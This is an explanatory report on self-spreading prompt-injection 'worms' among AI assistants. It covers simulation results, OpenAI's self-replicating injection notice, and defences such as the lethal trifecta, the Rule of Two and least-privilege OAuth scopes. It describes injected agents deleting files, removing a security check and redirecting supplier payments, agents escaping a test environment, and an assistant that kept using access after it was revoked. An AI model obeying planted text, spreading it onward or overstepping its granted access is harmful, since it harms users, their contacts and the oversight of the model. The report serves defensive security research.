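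The planted file infected 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% running Kimi-K2.6, 85% running GPT-OSS-120B and 98% running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share that also kept enough of the instructions to pass the attack on was lower, at 32% for Luna and 71% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro often kept the aim of the instructions but reworded the rest.

In these runs, an infected assistant sent the files it wrote to an outside service that the attacker controlled. The service returned each file with a fresh copy of the planted text, so copying errors had little chance to build up. It also gave the attacker the files, and 96% to 100% of infected assistants sent at least one. The researchers argue that the assistants still did the copying, since each wrote the attacker's aim into its draft before contacting the service. This fairly describes the logs, but the researchers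 accept that the main results do not measure how well an assistant could reproduce the full text unaided.

They tested that separately on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the service, the planted file infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, and the attack reached a second assistant in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. (These figures count only assistants that could pass the attack on, so they are not directly comparable with the 38% to 98% above.) The attack failed mainly because assistants that had the planted text in memory left it out of the files they wrote. They omitted it from 32% of files at the first stage and about 65% at the next two. The attack spread more easily through workplace tasks than private ones. It reached a second assistant in half of the healthcare runs but only a tenth of the personal productivity runs, though each of those figures is based on about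 ten runs.

Other features of the simulation also favoured the attacker. The researchers checked that files would eventually expose every person in a workflow, which may not happen in a real office. They also tuned the planted text separately for each model, whereas Ana and Ben might use different products. None of the four models was among the strongest available. The researchers tried Grok 4.6, a more capable model, but stopped because of the cost before finding text that spread reliably. They see this as a sign that stronger models make an attack more expensive, but do not claim that those models are immune.

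Harmful aims spread less easily than harmless ones. When the researchers repeated the test using only aims such as weakening a security control or falsifying a record, the share of infected assistants fell from 38% to 27% for Luna, but only from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Luna may have been more likely to recognise the dangerous requests, but a model that recognises only those will still pass on plenty of false information.

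### How far a chain gets

To estimate how likely the attack is to get from Ana to a customer's supplier, the researchers used hop survival, written S(h), which is the proportion of runs in which the attack reached at least hop h. The average share of infected assistants does not measure this. The researchers count infection by the original planted file as hop 1, so hop 2 is the first transfer from one assistant to another.

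If the chance of continuing is the same at every hop, a simple formula describes the whole chain:

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

Here S(1) is the chance that the planted file infects anyone, and p is the chance that a chain which has reached one hop goes on to the next. To reach hop 4, the attack has to infect a first assistant and then continue three times. For GPT-5.6 Luna, S(1) was 0.80 and the researchers estimated p at 0.71:

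S(4) = 0.80 × 0.71³ ≈ 0.29

In the actual runs, 0.24 of the chains reached hop 4. The difference comes largely from how the two figures treat chains that ran out of time. A chain that got to hop 3 just before the simulation ended might have gone further, but the observed figure counts it as a failure to reach hop 4. The estimate of p does not. It divides the number of successful continuations by the successes plus the chains that really stopped:

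p = continuations ÷ (continuations + genuine stops)

A chain that reaches hop 3 and goes no further adds two continuations and one stop. The stop is not counted if the simulation ends within three time steps of the chain reaching hop 3, or if every assistant is already infected. The researchers chose three steps because nine in ten transfers happened within that time. Some workflows had only three assistants, so no chain in them could reach hop 4, however susceptible the model was.

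Luna's results at the earlier hops are consistent with this explanation. The formula gives 0.57 for hop 2 and 0.40 for hop 3, which match the observed values. The gap appears only at hop 4, when more chains had run out of time or assistants. It is also within the uncertainty in Luna's p, whose 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77 would put hop 4 anywhere from 0.20 to 0.37.

The cut-off matters much more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 65 of 69 chains were still spreading or had infected everyone when the simulation ended. The last column of this table gives the result of the same formula for all four models.

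| Model | Assistants infected | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4, observed | Estimated p | Hop 4, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

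The models look fairly similar at hop 1, where the planted file infected somebody in at least 78% of runs. After that, the number of surviving chains halved every two hops for Luna and about every four hops for Kimi. A test that only measures whether an assistant will follow a hostile email would miss much of this difference.

The formula also shows why it is worth interfering with onward transmission. Suppose a defence halved Luna's p, from 0.71 to 0.355:

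S(4) = 0.80 × 0.355³ ≈ 0.04

Halving p cuts the chance of reaching hop 4 to about an eighth, because the reduction applies three times. Halving S(1), the chance of the first infection, would lower it only to 0.14. The two defences protect the first person Ana's assistant might infect, at hop 2, equally well. Reducing p better protects people further away, who have no say in how Ana sets up her assistant.

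This is only a calculation, and nobody has shown that a particular defence halves p. But the researchers did measure where chains broke. Assistants that read an infected file usually adopted the attacker's aim (69% of the time with Luna, every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The researchers followed infected memories for up to 15 time steps and found no measurable loss of the aim. Most of the loss came when assistants wrote new files. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro put the aim into about 85% of what they wrote, and Luna and Kimi did so about half as often. So the files an assistant is about to share are a good place to look for planted text.

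### Larger groups and the reproduction number

The researchers also ran each model on three larger simulations, each with 30 people, about 190 tasks and three planted files. The attack reached 90% to 100% of assistants running GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77% to 97% with Kimi and 60% to 80% with Luna. The longest chains reached hop 8. Luna's share is higher than in the smaller workflows, but the larger simulations had more planted files and much more time, so the results are not comparable.

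Hop survival follows only the longest chain in a run. To measure how the attack branches, the researchers used the reproduction number from epidemiology, R, which is the average number of others that each infected individual infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. An attack with a p of 0.71 can still have an R above 1, because one assistant may infect several others even if many infect none.

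Assistants that caught the attack in the first 15 time steps infected an average of 1.3 others with Luna and 2.1 with Kimi, with the other two models in between. R then fell below 1 for every model as clean assistants ran out. These numbers are rough because they rest on 19 to 30 early infections per model, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised Kimi's average. The researchers also set up the sharing so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily, so an R above 1 in these runs does not mean that R would be above 1 in a real company.

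The spread was very uneven. Across the twelve large runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the top 20% of spreaders caused 69% of the transmissions. This was only partly because late infections had less time to spread. Among assistants infected by step 30, the top 20% still caused 62%. The three biggest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each had more assistants reading its files than any other assistant in its run.

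The assistants of well-connected people were about as easy to infect as others. Among assistants that had at least five turns, the attack eventually infected 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few. But once infected, those with many readers could spread the attack to more assistants. If Ana writes the weekly report that the whole department opens, a compromise of her assistant matters more than a compromise of Ben's, even if both run the same software with the same settings. The researchers therefore suggest screening the most widely shared files first.

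That advice would have helped less with Luna. No Luna assistant infected more than three others, and the 20% that infected the most caused 49% of transmissions. Of the 42 assistants that the attack never infected in the large runs, 17 had resisted it, reading at least one infected file without taking up its contents. Fifteen of those 17 were Luna assistants. One of the 17 had read six infected versions.

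### Files that outlast the clean-up

A single file could cause most of an outbreak. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an assistant wrote an infected file at step 5, and that file directly infected 14 other assistants over the next 41 steps. Counting the assistants that those 14 went on to infect, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, one branch of the outbreak infected no assistants for 23 steps, then started spreading again because its files were still in use.

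A planted file could still compromise other assistants after one had resisted it. In a third run, the first assistant to read such a file did not adopt the attacker's goal, but three others that read it later did. Those three and the assistants downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections.

For this reason, *Share-Borne AI Virus* warns that resetting an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak. If Ana erased everything her assistant had stored, then asked it the next day to update the same report, it could be infected again. The researchers inferred this from how long files stayed infectious and did not test it by wiping memories during a run. The inference is still strong, because a wiped assistant is in much the same position as one that has never seen the file. Any clean-up has to deal with shared files as well as memories.

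The researchers tested a way to keep planted text out of memory. OpenClaw normally saves whatever the model decides to remember, without any check. The team gave lists of stored memories to Jev, a classifier that estimates the probability that the answer to a question is yes. The question was whether a list showed signs of prompt injection. Jev flagged all 104 infected lists from the main attack and none of 104 ordinary ones.

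But the ordinary lists contained only facts and preferences, such as how someone commuted. When the researchers added legitimate instructions to 24 lists, such as a rule to always confirm the total before ordering, the classifier flagged all 24. It was detecting instructions in general, which people have good reasons to ask an assistant to remember.

When the researchers reworded the question to ask whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user, the false alarms fell from 24 to 4, and the classifier still caught every infected list from the main attack. The remaining false alarms involved chores such as archiving chat logs every week, which resemble an order to send data somewhere.

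Checking who gave an instruction is a better test than checking whether the text contains one, but how well it would work in practice is harder to judge. Four false alarms out of 24 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 5% to 37% on memories of this kind. The team ran the classifier on lists saved from finished simulations, so they did not measure how much it would have slowed an outbreak. The planted text also had not needed to get past the classifier, and a determined attacker would adapt the text to try to evade it. The classifier also missed four of five lists that contained a false belief with no instruction attached. Such a belief would not spread by itself, but it could still lead Ana's assistant to give her a wrong answer.

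Blocking the attacker's outside service would have stopped the main version of the attack. An assistant that could contact only approved sites, or had to ask its user before uploading to a new one, could not have fetched the fresh copies. The version that didn't use the service would have continued, though it spread much less.

### OpenAI's notice

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a notice titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". The company had found that text planted in an email or file could get its models to carry out a task and also copy that text into their output.

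The finding came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models so that it can make them more robust. GPT-Red tries a prompt, observes the response and tries again. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI found the self-copying injections in June while training GPT-5.6 against such attacks. OpenAI had given the attacking side the extra goal of getting a model to repeat the injection in public output, so it was looking for this behaviour. *Share-Borne AI Virus* says the injections emerged during that training, which could wrongly suggest that models began spreading instructions on their own.

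In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and arrange the next session. Hidden text in the email told the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The assistant did both, so its reply also contained the hidden text. The trick is mild but easy to overlook, because people are used to replies that quote the original message.

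Other attacks did more damage in the simulation. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes one in which an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file. In another, an agent removed a security check from a script used to build software. In a third, a series of Slack messages led an agent to send messages for the attacker and repost the injection. The email and file attacks involved research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, while the Slack attack involved GPT-5.5.

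In each example OpenAI published, one agent copies the text, but no second agent reads the copy and makes another, so in terms of hop survival the examples stop at hop 1. OpenAI also saw no effect outside the simulated tools it used for training and evaluation. *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the notice because the type of attack was new, not because of an incident.

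OpenAI is adding self-copying to the attacks it trains future models against, and it expects those models to resist better. GPT-5.6 Luna was the most resistant of the four models in the file-sharing study, though the attack still infected 38% of the assistants running on it. OpenAI's adversarial training of GPT-5.6 may partly explain Luna's greater resistance.

### Warnings of a real outbreak

When Morris II appeared, its creators expected AI worms in the wild within two to three years, or by March 2027 at the latest, according to a March 2024 WIRED story excerpted in Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here😱 #ComPromptMized* (2024). *Share-Borne AI Virus* later warned more specifically that products such as Grok Bot and Muse already combine lasting memory, file access and connections to outside services, though it did not test either product's safeguards.

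None of the research or reporting discussed here documents an outbreak among people's personal assistants. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI said in its notice that it had no sign of self-copying injections in real security incidents. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August and found no public case of the attack he was studying. That attack is narrower than a worm because it requires a hidden instruction to lie dormant across many agents, a later trigger, and destructive action from which the victims cannot recover. His finding therefore does not rule out simpler outbreaks.

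Not every event that looks like an outbreak is one. Researchers counted 506 posts with hidden instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The posts are evidence that people were trying to steer agents, but not that the instructions spread from agent to agent. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI security evaluation got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cross distinguishes that case from the worm finding because the agents had escaped from a test environment and had not been following an outsider's text. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recounts 2026 work on coding agents in which Wu and colleagues tried to pass an attack on through social media posts but did not get it to a second hop.

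A simple explanation for the lack of a known outbreak is that too few people have assistants yet. Muse has been available only since September 2026, and OpenClaw's users are mostly programmers. In the simulations, everybody had an assistant and used it for every file, and the early reproduction number (R), averaged over the four models, was 1.66. If only half of the people who open Ana's files used an assistant to read them, R would fall to roughly 0.83 and the outbreak would tend to die out. By the same rough reasoning, about 60% of readers would need to use susceptible assistants for R to stay above 1. An outbreak could also go unnoticed, since infected files would travel through ordinary sharing and few people read their assistant's memory.

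That calculation assumes assistants are scattered evenly among the population, and they aren't. A company that gives all its employees the same assistant comes close to the simulated conditions even if few people elsewhere have one, so it can't rely on low overall adoption for protection.

A company also has to look at spread beyond its own staff. Suppose each infected assistant at Ana's company infects 0.5 others there and 0.6 at Ben's, and each one at Ben's infects 0.5 others there and 0.6 at Ana's. Neither company could sustain an outbreak alone, since 0.5 is below 1, but together they could, because each infection leads to 1.1 new ones. For groups that differ, the equivalent of R is the spectral radius, a single growth rate calculated from the table of who infects whom. In a hypothetical case from Matsuoka, two groups are each below 1 separately but have a combined rate of 1.092. Isolating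 the groups from outside contact and limiting what their agents can store lowers that rate to 0.381.

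## Listing what an assistant can read, reach and send

How far a hostile email gets beyond Ana's assistant depends on what the assistant can read and where it can write. People usually approve connectors one at a time, so they may never see all of the assistant's permissions together. Listing those permissions before granting any of them shows people which combinations they are about to create.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests that companies work out three things about an agent. Its reachable surface is everything it can read, change or contact. Its effective blast radius is the damage that could still happen with the security controls working. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious thing it can do before someone or something else has to make a decision.

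If Ana's assistant can send mail without asking her, an attack may get as far as putting a false payment request in Ben's inbox. If she has to approve each message, it may only produce a draft. But as OpenAI warns, approval before sending doesn't undo the reading the assistant has already done. The assistant may also have other ways to get information out.

### The inventory

The inventory has to cover the inputs outsiders can write to, the private data the assistant can read, the channels through which it can affect other people, and what it remembers. Most services belong in more than one of these categories, so it is easier to compile the inventory service by service.

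| Service | Who can put text there | What it holds about other people | How it can affect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Messages written in confidence, attachments | Replies, forwarded mail, mail rules |
| Calendar | Often anyone who can send an invitation | Who is meeting whom, where and why | Invitations, changed or cancelled events |
| Shared files | Anyone who can edit a file or share a new one | Contracts, staff records, drafts | Edits that others will read, new sharing links |
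| Texts and chat | Anyone with the number, or any member of the channel | Private conversations, often going back years | Messages in the user's name |
| Web browser | The owner of any page it opens, and anyone who can post there | Whatever the signed-in accounts display | Forms, posts, purchases, data placed in web addresses |
| Memory | Nobody directly, but the assistant may save what it reads | Facts gathered from all the other services | Later actions that an old note influences |

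The second column records who can write to a service, not just who usually does. If Ana's settings let a stranger's invitation appear in her calendar, the calendar is an open input, even if she only gets invitations from colleagues.

Besides sending messages, an assistant can pass information to other people in several ways that are easy to miss. When it adds a guest to an event, the title and description go into the guest's calendar, where the guest's own assistant may read them. When it edits a shared document, the edit reaches everyone who opens the document. It can also create a mail rule, which the mail service applies to future messages, for instance by forwarding every invoice to another address. The forwarding continues even after Ana disconnects the assistant. The inventory should therefore include permission to change mail settings and any mail rules that already exist.

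Data can also leave through links and images that load automatically. EchoLeak, for example, got data out through the address of an image. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, includes even a link that the assistant offers the user to click. Emails to the user's own inbox can leak data too. In May 2026 Willison (2026) described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents email their own user without approval. Those emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, so opening one could send an attacker information, including links for downloading the user's files.

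An assistant can send out data even through a restricted browser. Anthropic had stopped Claude from opening web addresses it made up, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul showed that Claude's choice of links could reveal information, and obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had since removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

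For memory, the inventory should record what can make the assistant save a note, which later tasks use the note, and whether Ana can read and delete it. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that OpenClaw stored its user's commands and text from web pages the same way, with no expiry date and no label showing how far to trust each. The company sells security products, but the claim is specific enough for an owner to check. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a compromise written into OpenClaw's memory files can survive a restart.

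### The lethal trifecta

Once the inventory exists, two short rules help to pick out the dangerous combinations. Willison's "lethal trifecta", published on 16 June 2025, consists of:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data.

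If an agent has all three, Willison warns, an attacker can easily trick it into finding private data and sending it out. Vendors can fix individual products, but they cannot protect a user who assembles a dangerous combination from several vendors' tools. He therefore advises users to avoid the combination.

The ways an assistant can send data out are usually the easiest of the three to restrict, since any useful mail assistant needs the other two. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began releasing to personal accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data out. Willison approved of it because the limits do not depend on another AI model's judgement. Hostile text can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and make its answers wrong.

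The trifecta covers only theft of data. An assistant that deletes Ana's mail or cancels her meetings on a stranger's instructions has harmed her without sending the stranger any data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named rule for programmers working on the Chromium browser. Until research provides a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

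- it can process "untrustworthy inputs";
- it can have access to "sensitive systems or private data";
- it can "change state or communicate externally".

A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the earlier text is no longer in the model's input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

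| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Theft of private data | The most serious results of prompt injection, including unwanted actions |
| What the agent can access | Private data | Private data or any sensitive system |
| What the agent can do | Communicate in a way that could leak data | Communicate, or change anything |
| Where the limit applies | The whole combination of tools | One session |
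| If all three are present | Remove one | Remove one, start a new session or supervise |

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security. Without access to those, an agent can change things only where little is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

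Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule much stricter for personal assistants. Ana's email account is presumably a sensitive system, since a false message sent from it could make her lose money or her job. An assistant that reads web pages and can send from her address would then have all three properties, even if it could not open her old emails.

The limit on sessions has a gap when an assistant keeps memory between them. If the assistant saves a hostile note on Monday and loads it on Tuesday, the attacker's text carries over into the new session. Meta's wording leaves unclear whether saving a note counts as changing state. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) uses a version of the trifecta that counts writing to persistent memory as an external action. This is safer, at least if later sessions load the notes automatically.

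The exception for supervision works only if the supervisor refuses dangerous requests, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous action during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of those actions. Anthropic was promoting its reviewer, and approving an email is a different task from approving a computer command, but the result is still evidence against relying on people to refuse.

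Some at Anthropic think better models and reviewers have made these rules less necessary. A company that Anthropic hired made 720 prompt injection attempts, across 72 scenarios, against three Claude models using the automatic reviewer. None succeeded, and one Anthropic employee suggested that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that the reviewer could stop an attack hidden in a software package that a project appeared to need. Meta wrote its rule to last only until such defences become reliable, so the disagreement is about whether that has happened. This evidence doesn't settle the question for personal assistants, because the test covered coding agents, not assistants with a mailbox.

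### When several agents share the work

A user can comply with the Rule of Two by assigning reading and sending to different agents and still have the original problem. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One agent read suppliers' email but could not reach the bank, while another could make payments but never saw the email. Each agent complied with the rule, but the team did not, because the agents passed text to each other.

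To find such cases, Alhindi mapped which agents could pass text to which others, including through records that one agent wrote and another read. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can change state or send something out. Four of the five agents met that description. If Ana has one agent summarise her mail and another manage her calendar using the summaries, she needs a single inventory for both.

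### What the rules miss about contacts

Both rules focus mainly on harm to the user. Willison warns users about theft of their own private data, and Ayzenberg counts a system as sensitive if it matters to the agent's user. But a false invoice sent to Ben might contain nothing secret and cost Ana nothing.

Meta lists phishing messages to the user's friends among the possible attacks, but two of the fixes it suggests for an email assistant rely on the same relationships that a stepping-stone attack exploits. The first lets the assistant read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, and the second lets it send new mail only to trusted recipients. If an attacker has taken over a friend's account, or the friend's assistant, the hostile email will come from a trusted sender. Ben is one of Ana's trusted recipients, so her assistant could still send him the false invoice.

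As an alternative, Meta suggests having a human approve each draft, which would protect Ben if Ana reads carefully. Meta also presents the rule as a supplement to other precautions. But *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that the limit applies in the agent's own session, under its owner's control. Ben has no say in it and probably doesn't know whether Ana has set one.

### Counting paths

Slides from a UT Austin course describe every attack as an untrusted source paired with a "dangerous sink", a place where the agent can change or disclose something. Adding the private data the agent can read as a step between them shows which information could leak, and makes it quick to compare sets of permissions.

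The following example is invented. Ana's assistant has four open inputs (email, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages), three private stores (her mailbox, calendar and files) and three outlets (sending email, inviting guests to events and making live web requests). Each path goes from one input through one store to one outlet:

4 inputs × 3 stores × 3 outlets = 36 paths

| Set-up | Inputs | Stores | Outlets | Paths | What Ana gives up |
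|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything connected | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 | Nothing |
| No live web requests and no inviting guests | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | Up-to-date web pages, online forms, invitations sent for her |
| Calendar and files disconnected as well | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Checking when she is free, finding documents |

After the first change, the assistant can still read its vendor's stored copies of web pages, so web pages remain an input. The change also has to stop images in the assistant's answers and emails from loading, or data can still leave through the web. Outsiders could write to the calendar and files, so each was an input as well as a store, and disconnecting them removes two of each. In the two remaining paths, a hostile email or web page gets the assistant to email out something from Ana's mailbox.

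That is a large reduction, but the assistant can no longer reply to Ben and book the meeting, as Ana originally asked. She might prefer to keep the calendar and approve every outgoing message and invitation herself. She could also let the assistant write only drafts, which would close the email outlet and bring the count to zero, though the assistant could still mislead her with a false summary.

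Counting the assistant's memory as one more input and one more store raises the first total to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. If Ana disconnects her files, the assistant still has any notes it has already made from them, so she has to delete those before she can count the store as gone. A removal also lowers the total only if the assistant actually loses access. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an assistant in private testing kept accessing inboxes after users had revoked its access.

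Having thirty-six paths instead of two doesn't make an attack eighteen times as likely, because some paths are much easier to use than others and a single weakness in the model may make many of them usable at once. The number of paths also depends on how finely Ana divides things up. Counting each folder of files as a separate store would raise the number without changing the danger. The count also doesn't reflect how bad the result would be, and one path to a bank account may matter more than thirty to a list of restaurants.

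In Alhindi's experiment, outcomes varied across 40 runs even though the connections were the same in each. A malicious email, sent from a supplier's usual address as if the attacker had taken over the mailbox, asked any AI assistant reading it to change the supplier's bank account. The request reached the coordinating agent in 23 runs, and the agent changed the account in 7. The attacker received no money in any run.

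The zero doesn't show that payments were safe, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account details before the change. Only the next payment would have gone to the wrong account. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a simple program that passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the note never reached an agent. These rates come from one email and an old model, GPT-4o mini, so they are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would fail. They do show why removing a path altogether is safer than relying on the model not to follow it.

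### The people who never agreed

People usually skip the step of listing everyone exposed through the principal, which begins with the correspondents who wrote much of what is in the mailbox.

In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search the user's text messages, summarise group chats and send replies. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the person installing the plugin has to approve the access, but the other people in the conversations do not. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy specialist, compared it to spyware and complained that the people he messages would never be notified. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought "spyware" was a little too strong, since the feature is off until the user enables it, but still saw a significant risk to a channel that people have treated as secure. Encryption protects messages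 in transit between devices, but the plugin reads them after they arrive.

OpenAI limits the plugin so that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and does not build an index of the whole history. Conversations with ChatGPT stay on the Mac by default. If Ana stores one in the cloud, any text messages quoted in it go there too and may inform ChatGPT's memories, and someone who texted her years ago has no control over that choice.

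An assistant can search all of Ana's messages at once. She could always have forwarded Ben's message or taken a screenshot, but she would have had to choose that message. The problem can also arise without installing a plugin. Information Age's *Why is AI allowed to read my messages* points out that Google is adding AI summaries to Gmail, so its AI may process a private email because the recipient uses them. Microphones can expose people too. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* gives the example of Layla, whose assistant processes an entire private conversation that the other person had probably not agreed to have recorded.

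Ana can build most of her list from the inventory. The private stores show whose words and details the assistant can read, including people who are only mentioned in messages, such as a colleague's children or an employee on sick leave. The outlets show who could receive something sent in her name. She should also include people the assistant might ask for information. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes a hypothetical agent that needs its user's Social Security number. It phones the user's mother, who never installed the agent, because she tends to answer.

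For each person or group, Ana can note what the assistant could reveal about them, what it could send them and whether they know about it. She can also note a way to reach them outside the connected accounts, in case she needs to warn them that messages from her accounts didn't come from her. She can't realistically ask everyone who has ever emailed her for permission, but she can ask the few people a leak would hurt most, such as a friend hiding from a violent partner, or keep their messages out of the assistant's reach.

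Organisations belong on the list too. If Ana's contract with a client forbids her to share the client's documents with outside companies, approving a connector does not release her from that promise, and the client may want to know which vendor will process its files.

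## Granting the least authority a task needs

The inventory lists what Ana's assistant could do. Disconnecting a whole service shortens the list, but it also stops the assistant from doing useful tasks. Ana can instead keep the service connected and narrow the assistant's permissions, which limits what it can do there, how many people it can affect, and how long its access lasts.

The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued this principle of least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also limits the damage a hijacked assistant can do, although it doesn't make the assistant harder to fool.

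People seldom follow the principle closely, because working out what each task needs takes effort, and extra permissions cause no trouble until someone misuses them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub had more privilege than they needed.

### What OAuth asks the user to approve

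Most connectors get their access tokens through the OAuth 2.0 standard. The assistant's vendor lists the scopes it wants, and the mail provider shows Ana its own description of each one before she agrees or refuses.

The descriptions show how much each scope covers. The Gmail wording comes from Google's developer guide, and the calendar wording comes from Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants* and a later version of that reference. The last three rows give Microsoft's labels for its own permissions.

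| Permission | Provider's description |
|---|---|
| Gmail, full access | "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail" |
| gmail.readonly | "View your email messages and settings" |
| gmail.compose | "Manage drafts and send emails" |
| gmail.send | "Send email on your behalf" |
| Google Calendar, full access | "See, edit, share, and permanently delete all the calendars you can access" |
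| calendar.events | "View and edit events on all your calendars" |
| calendar.freebusy | "View your availability in your calendars" |
| Mail.Send | "Send mail as a user" |
| Calendars.Read | "Read user calendars" |
| Calendars.ReadBasic | "Read basic details of user calendars" |

Nearly all of these allow an action on the whole mailbox or every calendar. Ana can't use them to limit the assistant to reading one sender's messages or writing only to Ben. Google has some narrower scopes for add-ons, which work while the user has the add-on open, but they don't suit an assistant that works in the background.

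Google tells developers to request full Gmail access only if their app has to delete messages permanently without first moving them to the trash. Narrower scopes cover everything else. An assistant that requests full access just to read and answer mail is therefore requesting more than it needs, and Ana can see this on the consent screen.

Other excess permissions are harder to spot. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions connectors requested with the actions they offered. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and its Google Calendar connector requested 12 but needed only 5. ChatGPT's interface advertised both as read-only, but their permissions would have let them change or delete data. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested nothing extra, but its Google storage connector requested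 permissions covering 45 operations when it needed 27. The vendors may have changed these requests since 2025. A connector's token can still allow actions that the connector doesn't offer its user, and the mail provider enforces only the token's limits.

There may also be no single smallest grant. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones had two or more grants that could not be reduced any further, each allowing something the others did not. To manage application registrations, for instance, a program could hold either one Microsoft permission that reaches 243 operations, 153 of which change something, or a pair that reaches 297, of which only 20 do. The pair leaves less room for tampering but more for snooping.

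The choice between minimal grants is sometimes easy because their reach differs so much. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. When six frontier models made the choice, they picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time but the one with the narrowest reach only 74.1% of the time. These rates come from tasks built from the tables, and nobody knows how often a working assistant faces such a choice.

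### Acting as the user or for the user

An assistant can act as Ana, so that a service can't distinguish the two, or it can act for her under its own identity. If somebody has cancelled a meeting, Ana can't tell from a log with only her name in it whether she or the assistant did it. An ordinary OAuth token usually helps a little, because the provider knows which app it issued the token to. But the app may have millions of users, and other services further along the chain may receive only Ana's identity.

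OAuth token exchange, which the internet's standards body published in 2020 as RFC 8693, can record both identities. The assistant sends the token server one token that represents Ana and another that represents itself, and names the service it wants to use. The server checks both and issues a new token. With invented values, the new token might contain these fields, which the standard calls claims:

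| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | Ana | Whose authority this is |
| act (actor) | Ana's assistant | Who is using it |
| aud (audience) | Calendar service | Where the token works |
| scope | View availability | What it permits |
| exp (expiry) | 3 pm today | When it stops working |

The actor claim lets the calendar service tell the assistant from Ana. The service might then let Ana share her calendar with outsiders but refuse the same request from her assistant. The standard calls this arrangement delegation. It uses the term impersonation when the claim is missing and the service cannot tell the two apart.

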